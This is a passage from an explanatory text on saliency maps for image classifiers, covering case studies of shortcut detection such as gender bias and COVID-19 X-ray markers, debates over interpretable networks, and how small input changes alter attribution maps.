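The other study measured whether people trusted VGG-16 or AlexNet more. VGG-16 performs better on this dataset, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers kept only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people could not tell from the predictions which network was better. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked them to compare the networks' reliability. A rating of 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 that it was slightly more reliable, and 0 that the two were equal, while negative ratings favoured AlexNet. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

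So people can sometimes pick the better of two networks from their maps alone. This study couldn't show whether they can judge a single prediction, because every prediction in it was correct. The workers may have judged only plausibility, choosing the map that looked more like the object, and the better network may just have happened to produce more plausible maps. With only two networks, it's hard to rule this out. Testing whether maps improve decisions requires a comparison group that sees no maps, which later controlled studies included.

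Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by comparing each method's maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. Its correlation is still far below 1, though part of the gap may come from the occlusion maps, which change with the size of the patch.

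### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find and repair a fault in a network. They took VGG-16, already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 relevant results for each profession from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%.

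The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. Its mistakes were consistent with this: it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

These percentages explain why the validation images didn't reveal the problem. A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 78% of doctors and 93% of nurses in images like these, or 85.5% overall if the two groups are the same size. The same rule would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

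The researchers then added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. For a nurse whom both networks classified correctly, the first network's map highlighted her face and the second's highlighted her short sleeves. For a doctor whom the first network had mistaken for a nurse, the second network's map highlighted the white coat and stethoscope.

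The count of men and women and the rise in accuracy don't depend on Grad-CAM being right. But retraining on different images can help for many reasons, so the evidence would have been stronger if the researchers had also retrained a second network on new images with the old gender balance. They could have found the bias without any map by sorting the errors by gender, but they would have had to think of gender first, and they got that idea from the maps.

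### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. But a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) says a major reason was that the networks had learned to use shortcuts, which are spurious features such as text on the image or the patient's position.

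In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as the earlier researchers to find out what the networks had learned. In the usual training data, the 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

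The networks lost half of their predictive performance when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the original X-rays, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

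The test on other hospitals' images showed that the networks had probably learned something spurious, but not what it was. DeGrave and colleagues then used expected gradients, the variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, with COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that identify the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders, and arrows that appeared only in the published figures.

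DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to check. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random patches had a larger effect. In the positive X-ray, the new marker lowered the log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and none of the random patches had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57.

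The random patches also make an X-ray look unnatural, so the much larger effect of the markers needs another explanation.

Testing a network on images from other hospitals can't expose every shortcut. The difference in patient position, for example, appeared in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could still do well at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that developers should have to use explanation methods before such networks are used in clinics.

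### A flaw in a chemistry network

In the doctor-and-nurse and COVID-19 cases, the fault was in the training data. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a fault in the design of a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions to several atoms in the same molecule. This was surprising because the atoms were bonded to different neighbours, which should affect their contributions.

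The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to. Because the researchers found this in the architecture itself, their finding did not depend on whether the attributions were accurate.

The same paper has another example that stops at the first step. A network sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Integrated Gradients highlighted phrases that people already use as rules, such as "how many", and others that could serve as new rules, such as "total number". It also gave "charles" a high attribution for the yes-or-no type in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. The researchers call this an undesirable correlation.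 Replacing "charles" with other names would have been an easy test, but they don't report one.

### More recent cases

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in models that learn without labels. It uses extensions of layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method.

One extension shows which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar. Researchers applied it to CLIP, a widely used network that learned from images and their captions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, it highlighted a text logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then added a logo to every image in a set of truck photographs, so that the logo no longer distinguished one type of truck from another. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

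Their other main example is a system that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free ones. The pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable share of the attribution fell on the background. When the researchers split the attributions by level of detail, they traced most of this share to very fine detail.

If the system relied on fine detail, it should do worse without it. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that improves image quality by smoothing the photographs, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Here, the explanation pointed to a weakness that the original test images had not exposed.

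Two papers from 2025 checked Grad-CAM against other evidence. In *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, a network predicted how active a yeast gene would be from a stretch of DNA, and Grad-CAM highlighted short patterns in the sequence. The researchers also replaced each of 80 letters in the sequence with each of the three alternatives, making 240 variants per sequence, and recorded how the prediction changed. The two methods largely agreed on the patterns. This is good evidence that the network uses these patterns, but only a laboratory experiment could show that yeast cells use them too.

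*Assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness through the combined analysis of prostate MRI* compared Grad-CAM maps with the pathology reports of 20 randomly selected patients. In 19, the highlighted area matched the region where pathologists had diagnosed cancer. Because the pathology reports are independent of the network, this comparison is a stronger check on location than the judgement of someone looking at the map. It doesn't show which property of the tissue the network used.

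### From a hypothesis to a test

In the successful searches for faults, the researchers used a map to form a hypothesis and then confirmed it another way. They counted the men and women in the training images, swapped markers, examined the model's architecture or changed how the photographs were resized.

This supports the claim that maps are a useful source of hypotheses about what a network relies on. A map doesn't have to be accurate in every pixel, or even right most of the time, as long as wrong hypotheses fail the test and testing takes little effort. How often maps suggest wrong hypotheses is unknown, because these papers report the hypotheses that worked and don't count the others. The error rate matters little if a test takes seconds, but much more if each test requires collecting new images and retraining the network.

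The successes don't justify treating a sensible-looking map as proof that a network is sound. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2026) comes close to this by presenting Grad-CAM maps that highlight tumours as a way to validate the basis of the model's predictions. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system* (2025), a study of a network that screens retinal photographs, Grad-CAM maps highlighted abnormalities such as haemorrhages for false alarms as well as for correct detections, so a highlighted abnormality did not show that the prediction was right.

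A heatmap can also miss a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used a different method to examine COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, and found that overall sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive images from negative ones. A heatmap has no obvious way to show this, because these are properties of the whole image.

Sometimes the spurious feature isn't in the image being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of animal photographs that had learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training images. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified photograph without the patch, it did not reveal the cause, and they had to trace the error back to the training images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a different result for a marker planted in one corner.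 The network's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point was in that corner for 100% of the marked images and 92% of the unmarked ones. Someone with only unmarked images might therefore see a puzzling bright corner or no clue at all.

The successes also only partly support the argument from individual decisions. That argument is about a doctor with one patient, but these researchers found faults that affected whole networks or datasets, which developers were in a position to fix. Developers can look at many maps before they settle on a hypothesis, or use software to cluster thousands of them. None of these studies examined whether a map helped doctors make better decisions about a patient.

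A radiologist could still test a hypothesis about a single image. If the map for an X-ray highlights a laterality marker, the radiologist could cover the marker, run the network again and distrust the prediction if the score changes a lot. Covering a few random patches of the same size would show how much of the change comes from the covering itself. This takes very little time, but it only works for features the radiologist can remove without spoiling the rest of the image, which excludes the outline of the heart.

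## The cases for abandoning heatmaps and for restricting their use

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a well-known critic of heatmaps, argues that medicine and criminal justice should use models that people can understand directly, instead of adding explanations to models they can't. But she accepts that explanations can reveal a shortcut. One network relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflected the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the existing one would have exposed this.

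### Where the network looked and what it did there

Rudin's main objection to heatmaps is that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user how the network uses it. She shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they can't explain why the network chose one label over the other. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Many maps mainly highlight edges, and Rudin points out that such maps could look the same for every class even if the network were always wrong.

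Her example uses attention maps, and Grad-CAM often does better at separating classes, as it did with the colours of the fire hydrant. But it can fail in the same way. Suppose the only active feature map detects fur, with a weight of 2 for "husky" and 0.02 for "flute". The values in the husky map are 100 times larger, but if software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, the two pictures are identical. Using one colour scale for both classes would show the difference, but not whether a bright patch on the dog's head came from the ears, the markings or the texture of the fur.

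Rudin also argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell when it is wrong.

This argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which fit a second model to the first one's predictions. Integrated Gradients doesn't use a second model, but the single number it gives each feature still can't describe the whole network. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries or trends instead of explanations.

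### Guessing what mattered

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in medicine a false hope. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise that argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanations may help people understand a model in general, but users often can't judge whether an explanation makes sense for one patient and have to rely on intuition.

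*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes how a heatmap can fail to show a dermatologist what a network used. Suppose the map highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a sign of melanoma and assumes that the network used it. If the area also contains a ruler or a surgical skin mark, the network may have used that instead. If the area contains nothing relevant, the dermatologist cannot tell what the prediction was based on.

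Suppose a network relies on a genuine sign in 80 of 100 patients and on ink beside the lesion in the other 20. All 100 lesions show the sign and have ink beside them, so the maps highlight the same area every time. Seeing the map doesn't change the 80% chance that the network used the sign, but a doctor who finds the sign in the highlighted area will probably feel more certain that it did.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this an "illusion of interpretability" and describes it as a particular risk when a map agrees with clinical intuition. In a 2021 article (reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*), Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an explanation has made a black box clearer.

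Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns certain kinds of data, such as images. If a method highlights a patient's glucose level in a health record, the doctor knows what that feature means. But when a kidney is highlighted in an image, the network may have responded to something other than what the doctor recognises as a kidney. Cinà and colleagues thus defend explanations in general but concede the problem for heatmaps. They also recommend training users, noting that researchers misuse p-values and nobody thinks significance tests should be abandoned as a result. Training can make doctors more cautious about a heatmap, but they still can't tell from it which feature in the highlighted area mattered.

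### Networks designed to be interpretable

Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning, but Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability are possible for them without losing accuracy.

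Prototype networks compare parts of a photograph with learned examples. In the original design, ProtoPNet, a convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, and each prototype is a vector taken from a patch of a training image. The network finds the grid cell most similar to each prototype and calculates a weighted sum of the similarities. Suppose a bird's throat has a similarity of 0.9 to a red-throat prototype with a weight of 2, and its wing has a similarity of 0.5 to a barred-wing prototype with a weight of 1. The score for the species is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and the user can inspect both pairs of patches.

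Training these networks usually takes several stages, because the prototypes have to be adjusted as the features change. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the prototypes in advance. Each class has a few channels of its own, for example three. At each cell of the grid, a softmax across all the channels prevents the cell from strongly supporting more than one. The network takes each channel's highest value over the grid, adds up these values for each class, and predicts the class with the largest sum. The explanation is the set of cells where that class's channels reached their highest values.

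The network may have used more than the patch shown to the user, because a cell in a deep layer can depend on pixels far outside the patch beneath it. A prototype can also stand for more than one thing. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows one that responds to both a bird's head and its wing.

B-cos networks change the calculation inside each layer. For an input vector x and weights w of length 1, an ordinary linear unit without an added constant returns ‖x‖ × cos(x, w), where the cosine measures how closely x and w point in the same direction. A B-cos unit returns:

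‖x‖ × cos(x, w) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, a cosine of 1 gives ‖x‖, but a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25‖x‖ instead of 0.5‖x‖. A unit can therefore produce a large output only when its weights resemble its input, which pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

For any one image, a B-cos network reduces to one multiplier per input number. Multiplying each input by its multiplier gives a contribution map that adds up exactly to the class score, with no need for a baseline. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *B-cosification* that many ordinary networks can be summarised in a similar way, with the gradients as multipliers, but that this summary leaves out the added constants and is usually hard to interpret. B-cos networks also receive each colour value together with 1 minus that value. A black pixel therefore enters as three zeros and three ones and can receive a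 contribution, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives it zero.

But an exact total doesn't show what would happen if the input changed. Take a B-cos unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input vector (1, 1). The cosine between the weights and the input vector is about 0.71, so the output is about 0.71, all of it credited to the first input. The second input has a contribution of 0, but setting it to 0 raises the output to 1, because the input vector then points in the same direction as the weights.

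### Accuracy and other costs

Arya and colleagues compared ordinary networks, B-cos networks trained from scratch, and ordinary networks they had converted to B-cos and trained further. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
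| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti, a very small vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B, a larger vision transformer | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Whether making a network interpretable lowers its accuracy depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. Converting ResNet-50 raised accuracy slightly with the original weights but lowered it by 3.6 points with newer weights, which were trained for longer and on more varied images. Longer training also helps B-cos networks. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, but the ordinary ResNet-50, which has far fewer layers, reached 80.9%.

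The evidence on prototype networks is also mixed. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL consistently beat ordinary networks of the same architecture on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), however, describes matching the accuracy of black boxes as an unresolved challenge. *Personalized Interpretability* lists accuracies of 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for ProtoPool, a later design, on a dataset of 200 bird species. Purity, which measures how consistently a prototype matches the same body part, was low for both and lower for ProtoPool, at 0.35 out of 1 compared with 0.44 for ProtoPNet.

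A model that looks interpretable may also get its accuracy from something other than its interpretable part. Concept bottleneck networks first score named concepts, such as a curved beak, and then predict the class from those scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the correct concept labels for a bird dataset reached only about 37% accuracy, although researchers typically report over 70% for the full networks on the same dataset. The concept scores must therefore carry information beyond the named concepts, or the networks must use information that bypasses the scores.

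Arya and colleagues note that training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars. On average, their converted networks needed about a fifth of the training to match B-cos networks trained from scratch. Some later B-cos networks allow added constants. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) says that these networks remain highly interpretable in tests but lose the theoretical guarantees.

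B-cos networks do well when researchers combine photographs of different classes into a grid and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the photograph of the class being explained. For ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues got 87.6% with a network converted to B-cos, against 21.4% for the equivalent linear summary of the ordinary network. On two other architectures, the converted networks also beat Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients applied to the ordinary ones. B-cos maps can score lower than Grad-CAM on medical images. In one test in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network overlapped with the target areas by 15.6% on average, against 1.6% to 4.6% for the B-cos networks' own maps. Overlap favours smooth blobs over fine detail, so this doesn't show that Grad-CAM was more faithful.

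An interpretable network also can't explain another network's predictions. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier, converting a copy to B-cos changes its weights and some of its predictions, so the copy's explanation for a patient may not be the reason the original flagged that patient. There is therefore still an argument for attribution methods where the network can't be replaced, though Rudin would answer that high-stakes decisions justify replacing it. Babic and colleagues go further and would accept some loss of accuracy where fair procedure matters, according to HealthExec.

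### Relying on validation

The other alternative is to test whether a system works, without explaining it. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown they work. On this view, a hospital should ask for randomised trials of a diagnostic network.

Cinà and colleagues agree that validation is essential, but argue that we don't have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may not resemble the patients a hospital treats. An explanation could help developers reject an implausible model before a trial starts. The COVID-19 example supports this argument, but it doesn't support showing maps to doctors, because developers can check the maps before anyone uses the network.

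### Maps as hypotheses

People who would restrict heatmaps rather than abandon them accept most of these criticisms. They treat a heatmap as a suggestion about what to test.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, recommend posing a concrete question and running the model many times to answer it. "Why did the network predict pneumonia?" is too vague, but a researcher can answer "Does the score change when the hospital's marker changes?" by replacing the marker with many alternatives and recording the scores.

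If such a test settles the question, a map is nearly unnecessary for studying a single region of the image. Dividing a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid gives 49 squares, and covering each in turn takes only 49 runs. But there are 1,176 pairs of squares and about 563 trillion possible combinations, and a map can help a researcher decide which of these to try. It can also draw attention to something nobody thought of testing, as it did with gender in the classifier of doctors and nurses.

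Medical authors have proposed similar limits:

- *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of software that detects a cancer of the gullet, wants researchers to compare maps with areas marked by experts and test their stability. It says that interpretability should support clinical validation but never replace it.
- *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that no method it examined met all its criteria, and calls for critical evaluation before maps become part of medical software.
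- *Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes documenting the properties of each method so that users can choose one for their purpose. A radiologist in its user study did not expect a map to highlight as little as possible, a property that researchers often consider essential, because radiologists are used to noise in medical images.

Under these limits, a developer may use a heatmap to look for shortcuts, and a hospital may use one to locate lesions if it has measured how accurately the heatmap locates them, but no one may cite a heatmap as proof that a prediction is sound.

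### Where the three positions disagree

One dispute is whether instability discredits a method. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that small changes to an image can greatly alter a map without changing the predicted class. Critics see this as a reason not to rely on the map, and Chang and Lipson (2019), in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, list the robustness of saliency maps as a myth. Defenders can reply that how the network reaches its prediction may have changed, as in the example of the cat and the fence. Those who would restrict the use of maps want them tested with perturbations that occur in practice, such as compression.

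The second dispute is about what a map shows beyond the input it was made for. Defenders need only claim that it explains one prediction, but users often want to know what would happen if a feature were different. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting this, even for inputs close to the original. Ghassemi and colleagues, by contrast, see some value in explanations of a model's general behaviour but not in explanations of individual cases. The middle position is that a pattern across many maps is worth testing, but a single map provides little information about other patients.

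People also disagree about what should happen to a map when the network changes. Both sides should expect a faithful map to change when random weights replace the trained ones. It is less clear whether the maps should differ between two separately trained networks that make the same correct prediction. A critic may take different maps as a sign that neither reveals much about the disease. A defender can answer that the maps describe the networks, not the disease, and that the networks may have used different evidence. Anyone who uses maps only to suggest tests needs new maps and new tests after each update to the network.

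The last dispute is whether maps help the people who see them. Defenders expect maps to help doctors catch more of a network's mistakes. Critics expect maps to make doctors more confident but not more accurate. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), Grad-CAM maps did not make radiologists better at detecting a collapsed lung. Those in the middle think this depends on the task, so a map that helps a developer find a shortcut the network has learned may be useless to a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis.

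## How small changes to an input alter its map

The function f(a, b) = max(a, b) returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99) it returns 1.00, and only a affects the output there, so the gradient is (1, 0). Lowering a by 0.01 and raising b by 0.01 gives (0.99, 1.00). The function still returns 1.00, but now only b affects the output, so the gradient is (0, 1).

Integrated Gradients does no better. With a baseline of (0, 0), a is larger than b at every point after the baseline on the straight line to (1.00, 0.99), so a gets credit for the whole output and the attributions are (1.00, 0). On the line to (0.99, 1.00), b is larger, so the attributions are (0, 1.00). Changing each input by about 1% reverses the map without changing the output.

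Shapley values barely change in the same example. If a joins first, it adds 1.00 and b adds nothing. If b joins first, it adds 0.99 and a adds 0.01. The averages are 0.505 for a and 0.495 for b, and the small change to the input swaps them.

Convolutional networks contain many switches like this one. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, and a ReLU, a very common unit, outputs max(0, x). Flipping one switch usually has little effect on a map because thousands of others stay the same. But a change to a photograph can flip many at once, and the effect on the map depends heavily on the kind of change.

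### Changes chosen to alter the map

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the change that alters a map most while the prediction stays the same. They wrote this as a maximisation problem with two constraints:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over all δ

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

Here I(x) is the map for the image x, δ is the change to the image, and D measures how different the two maps are. The number ε limits the change to any one colour value. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the scale, and people can't tell the two images apart. The constraint on the predicted class distinguishes this from an ordinary adversarial example, which makes a network predict the wrong class.

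The researchers tried several versions of D. One lowers the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, because viewers often look at the centre of mass. They also tried to concentrate the attribution in a region they chose. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the bright part of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the network still predicted "trailer truck".

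The main test used 512 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The researchers mapped each one with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For comparison, they also raised or lowered every pixel at random by the full ε.

With ε = 8, even the random changes reduced the average overlap in the top 1,000 pixels to less than 30% for all three methods. The maps looked less different than this figure suggests. The researchers note that random changes did not substantially alter their overall shape, although small pockets were sensitive.

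The chosen changes reduced both the overlap and the rank correlation far more. They also moved the centre of mass, and the researchers judged that this shift matched the visible change in a map better than the other two measures did.

A chosen change is so much stronger than a random one because the effects of changing each pixel add up, whereas random effects mostly cancel. In a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs whose weights all have the same size w, moving every input by ε in the most effective direction changes the sum by 150,528 × ε × w. If the directions are random, the typical change is √150,528 × ε × w, or about 388 × ε × w. The chosen change is therefore about 388 times as large. By this reasoning, smaller images should be harder to attack. Ghorbani and colleagues did find more robust maps on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images, though they used a different network for it.

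Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb on every measure. One likely reason is that the change shrinks along the path from the photograph to the baseline. If the photograph changes by δ, the point halfway to the baseline changes by only δ/2, and points near the baseline hardly change.

Grad-CAM was not among the three methods, so these results don't show whether its maps are fragile. They also don't show how likely such changes are in practice, and a camera won't produce the worst possible change by accident. The danger is greater when someone has a reason to mislead. Ghorbani and colleagues mention a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

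### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that changes the input and the network together so that the changes cancel. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, list the property it tests as input invariance. Suppose a network's first layer computes w·x + b. Add a constant m to the input, and build a second network that has the same weights but b − w·m in place of b:

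w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = w·x + b

For each image, the first layers of the two networks give the same output, so all the later layers do too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should therefore be the same.

Plain gradients pass this test, because adding a constant to the input doesn't alter how fast the score changes with the input. Grad-CAM also passes, because the only layer it uses, a late one, is identical in the two networks. According to *Robust Explainability*, the gradient multiplied by the input fails, and Integrated Gradients fails with some baselines.

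The function 2x₁ + x₂ returns 5 at (1, 3). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. If we add 2 to both inputs and change the function to 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 to cancel the shift, it still returns 5 at the new point, (3, 5). But with the baseline still at zero, the attributions become 6 and 5, so x₁ now has the larger attribution.

The reply is that the baseline should shift too, because it stands for a particular image, and the image that was (0, 0) before the shift is (2, 2) after it. Measured from (2, 2), the attributions are 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 and 1 × (5 − 2) = 3, the same as before. This works for any network because shifting the input and baseline by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, and the second network has the same gradient at each shifted point as the first has at the original point.

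Shifting every pixel value by a constant can change an Integrated Gradients map if the baseline isn't shifted too. If black is 0 and white is 1, subtracting 1 from every value makes black −1 and white 0. A baseline of 0 then represents a white image instead of a black one, and those two baselines need not give the same map.

The test shows an easy mistake in using Integrated Gradients, not a flaw in its formula. Many networks receive images only after software has subtracted the average colour of the training data. For these networks, a baseline of zeros is a plain image in that average colour, not a black one, so two teams can both report "a zero baseline" and mean different images. The gradient multiplied by the input can be defended in the same way only if its users also say which value counts as zero.

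### The worst change nearby

Researchers call Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's worst-case measure of stability the local Lipschitz constant. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, write it in this form:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E(x) is the map for x, and the double bars measure length.

For max(a, b) at (1.00, 0.99), the nearest inputs with b larger than a are about 0.0071 away. The gradient there is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), a change of about 1.41, so the local Lipschitz constant is about 1.41 / 0.0071, or 200. But if the radius ε is 0.005, no input within range has b larger than a and the constant is 0, so a reported value means little without its ε.

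If L is known to be 5 for all input changes up to a length of 0.1, the user has a guarantee that no such change can move the map by more than 0.5, whether it comes from a camera, a file format or an adversary. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as rotating a photograph by a few degrees, which can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts.

The constant L measures only the worst change, not how common bad changes are. Two images can both have L = 200 even if almost any noise disturbs the map of one, while only a single unlikely combination of pixel changes disturbs the map of the other. L also doesn't show what the disturbance looks like, since a bright patch that moves from a tumour to a shoulder can change the map by the same distance as a thousand scattered specks. And because the formula doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, the worst change may be one that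 also changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

In practice, software has to search for the worst change and may miss it. The largest ratio it finds is only a lower limit on L, so a low measured value can't support the guarantee. Comparisons between methods also need a common scale, because multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies L by ten.

Researchers still use local Lipschitz constants. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports them for a new variant of Integrated Gradients on six architectures, and plots their full range across images as well as the mean. The range matters because a doctor looks at one image at a time, and the map for that image may be less stable than the mean suggests.

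### Rotation, noise and compression

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, FASS, tests attribution methods on changes that cameras and file formats might produce. They rotated photographs by 15°, moved them 20 pixels sideways, brightened them by 50%, added random noise, or saved them as JPEG files at quality 40. On four networks and three datasets, they compared Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to estimate Shapley values.

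Some of these changes are not small. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 of the 255 intensity levels, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues allowed a change of at most 8 levels.

FASS compares two maps only if the network predicts the same class before and after the change. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and the rotated photograph "fox". The first map is for "cat" and the second for "fox", so they should differ, and this isn't evidence against the attribution method. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that most earlier measures didn't separate such cases from real instability.

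The filter keeps a photograph if its top class stays the same, even if the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The researchers suggest also limiting how much the confidence can change. The filter removes the photographs on which the network's prediction changes most easily, so the results describe only those with more stable predictions. It also removes different photographs for noise than for rotation, so a comparison between the two is partly a comparison between different sets of images.

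The network may also use different evidence for the same prediction, as in the example of the cat and the fence. Jyoti and colleagues show an X-ray of a patient with lung cancer before and after watermarks are added. The network predicts cancer both times, but the second map highlights the watermarks. The researchers say the maps are not robust, but also take the second map as a sign that the network uses the watermarks. If it does, the change in the map correctly reflects a change in the evidence.

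For ImageNet, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* reports rank correlations of 0.97 for Grad-CAM and 0.60 for Integrated Gradients. According to its supplement, the paper rescales each correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so unrelated maps score 0.5 instead of the usual 0. It also measures the overlap between two maps' top 100 features with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the two lists share 48 features, the index is 48/152, or about 0.32.

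| ImageNet, all changes | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Published rank score, 0 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
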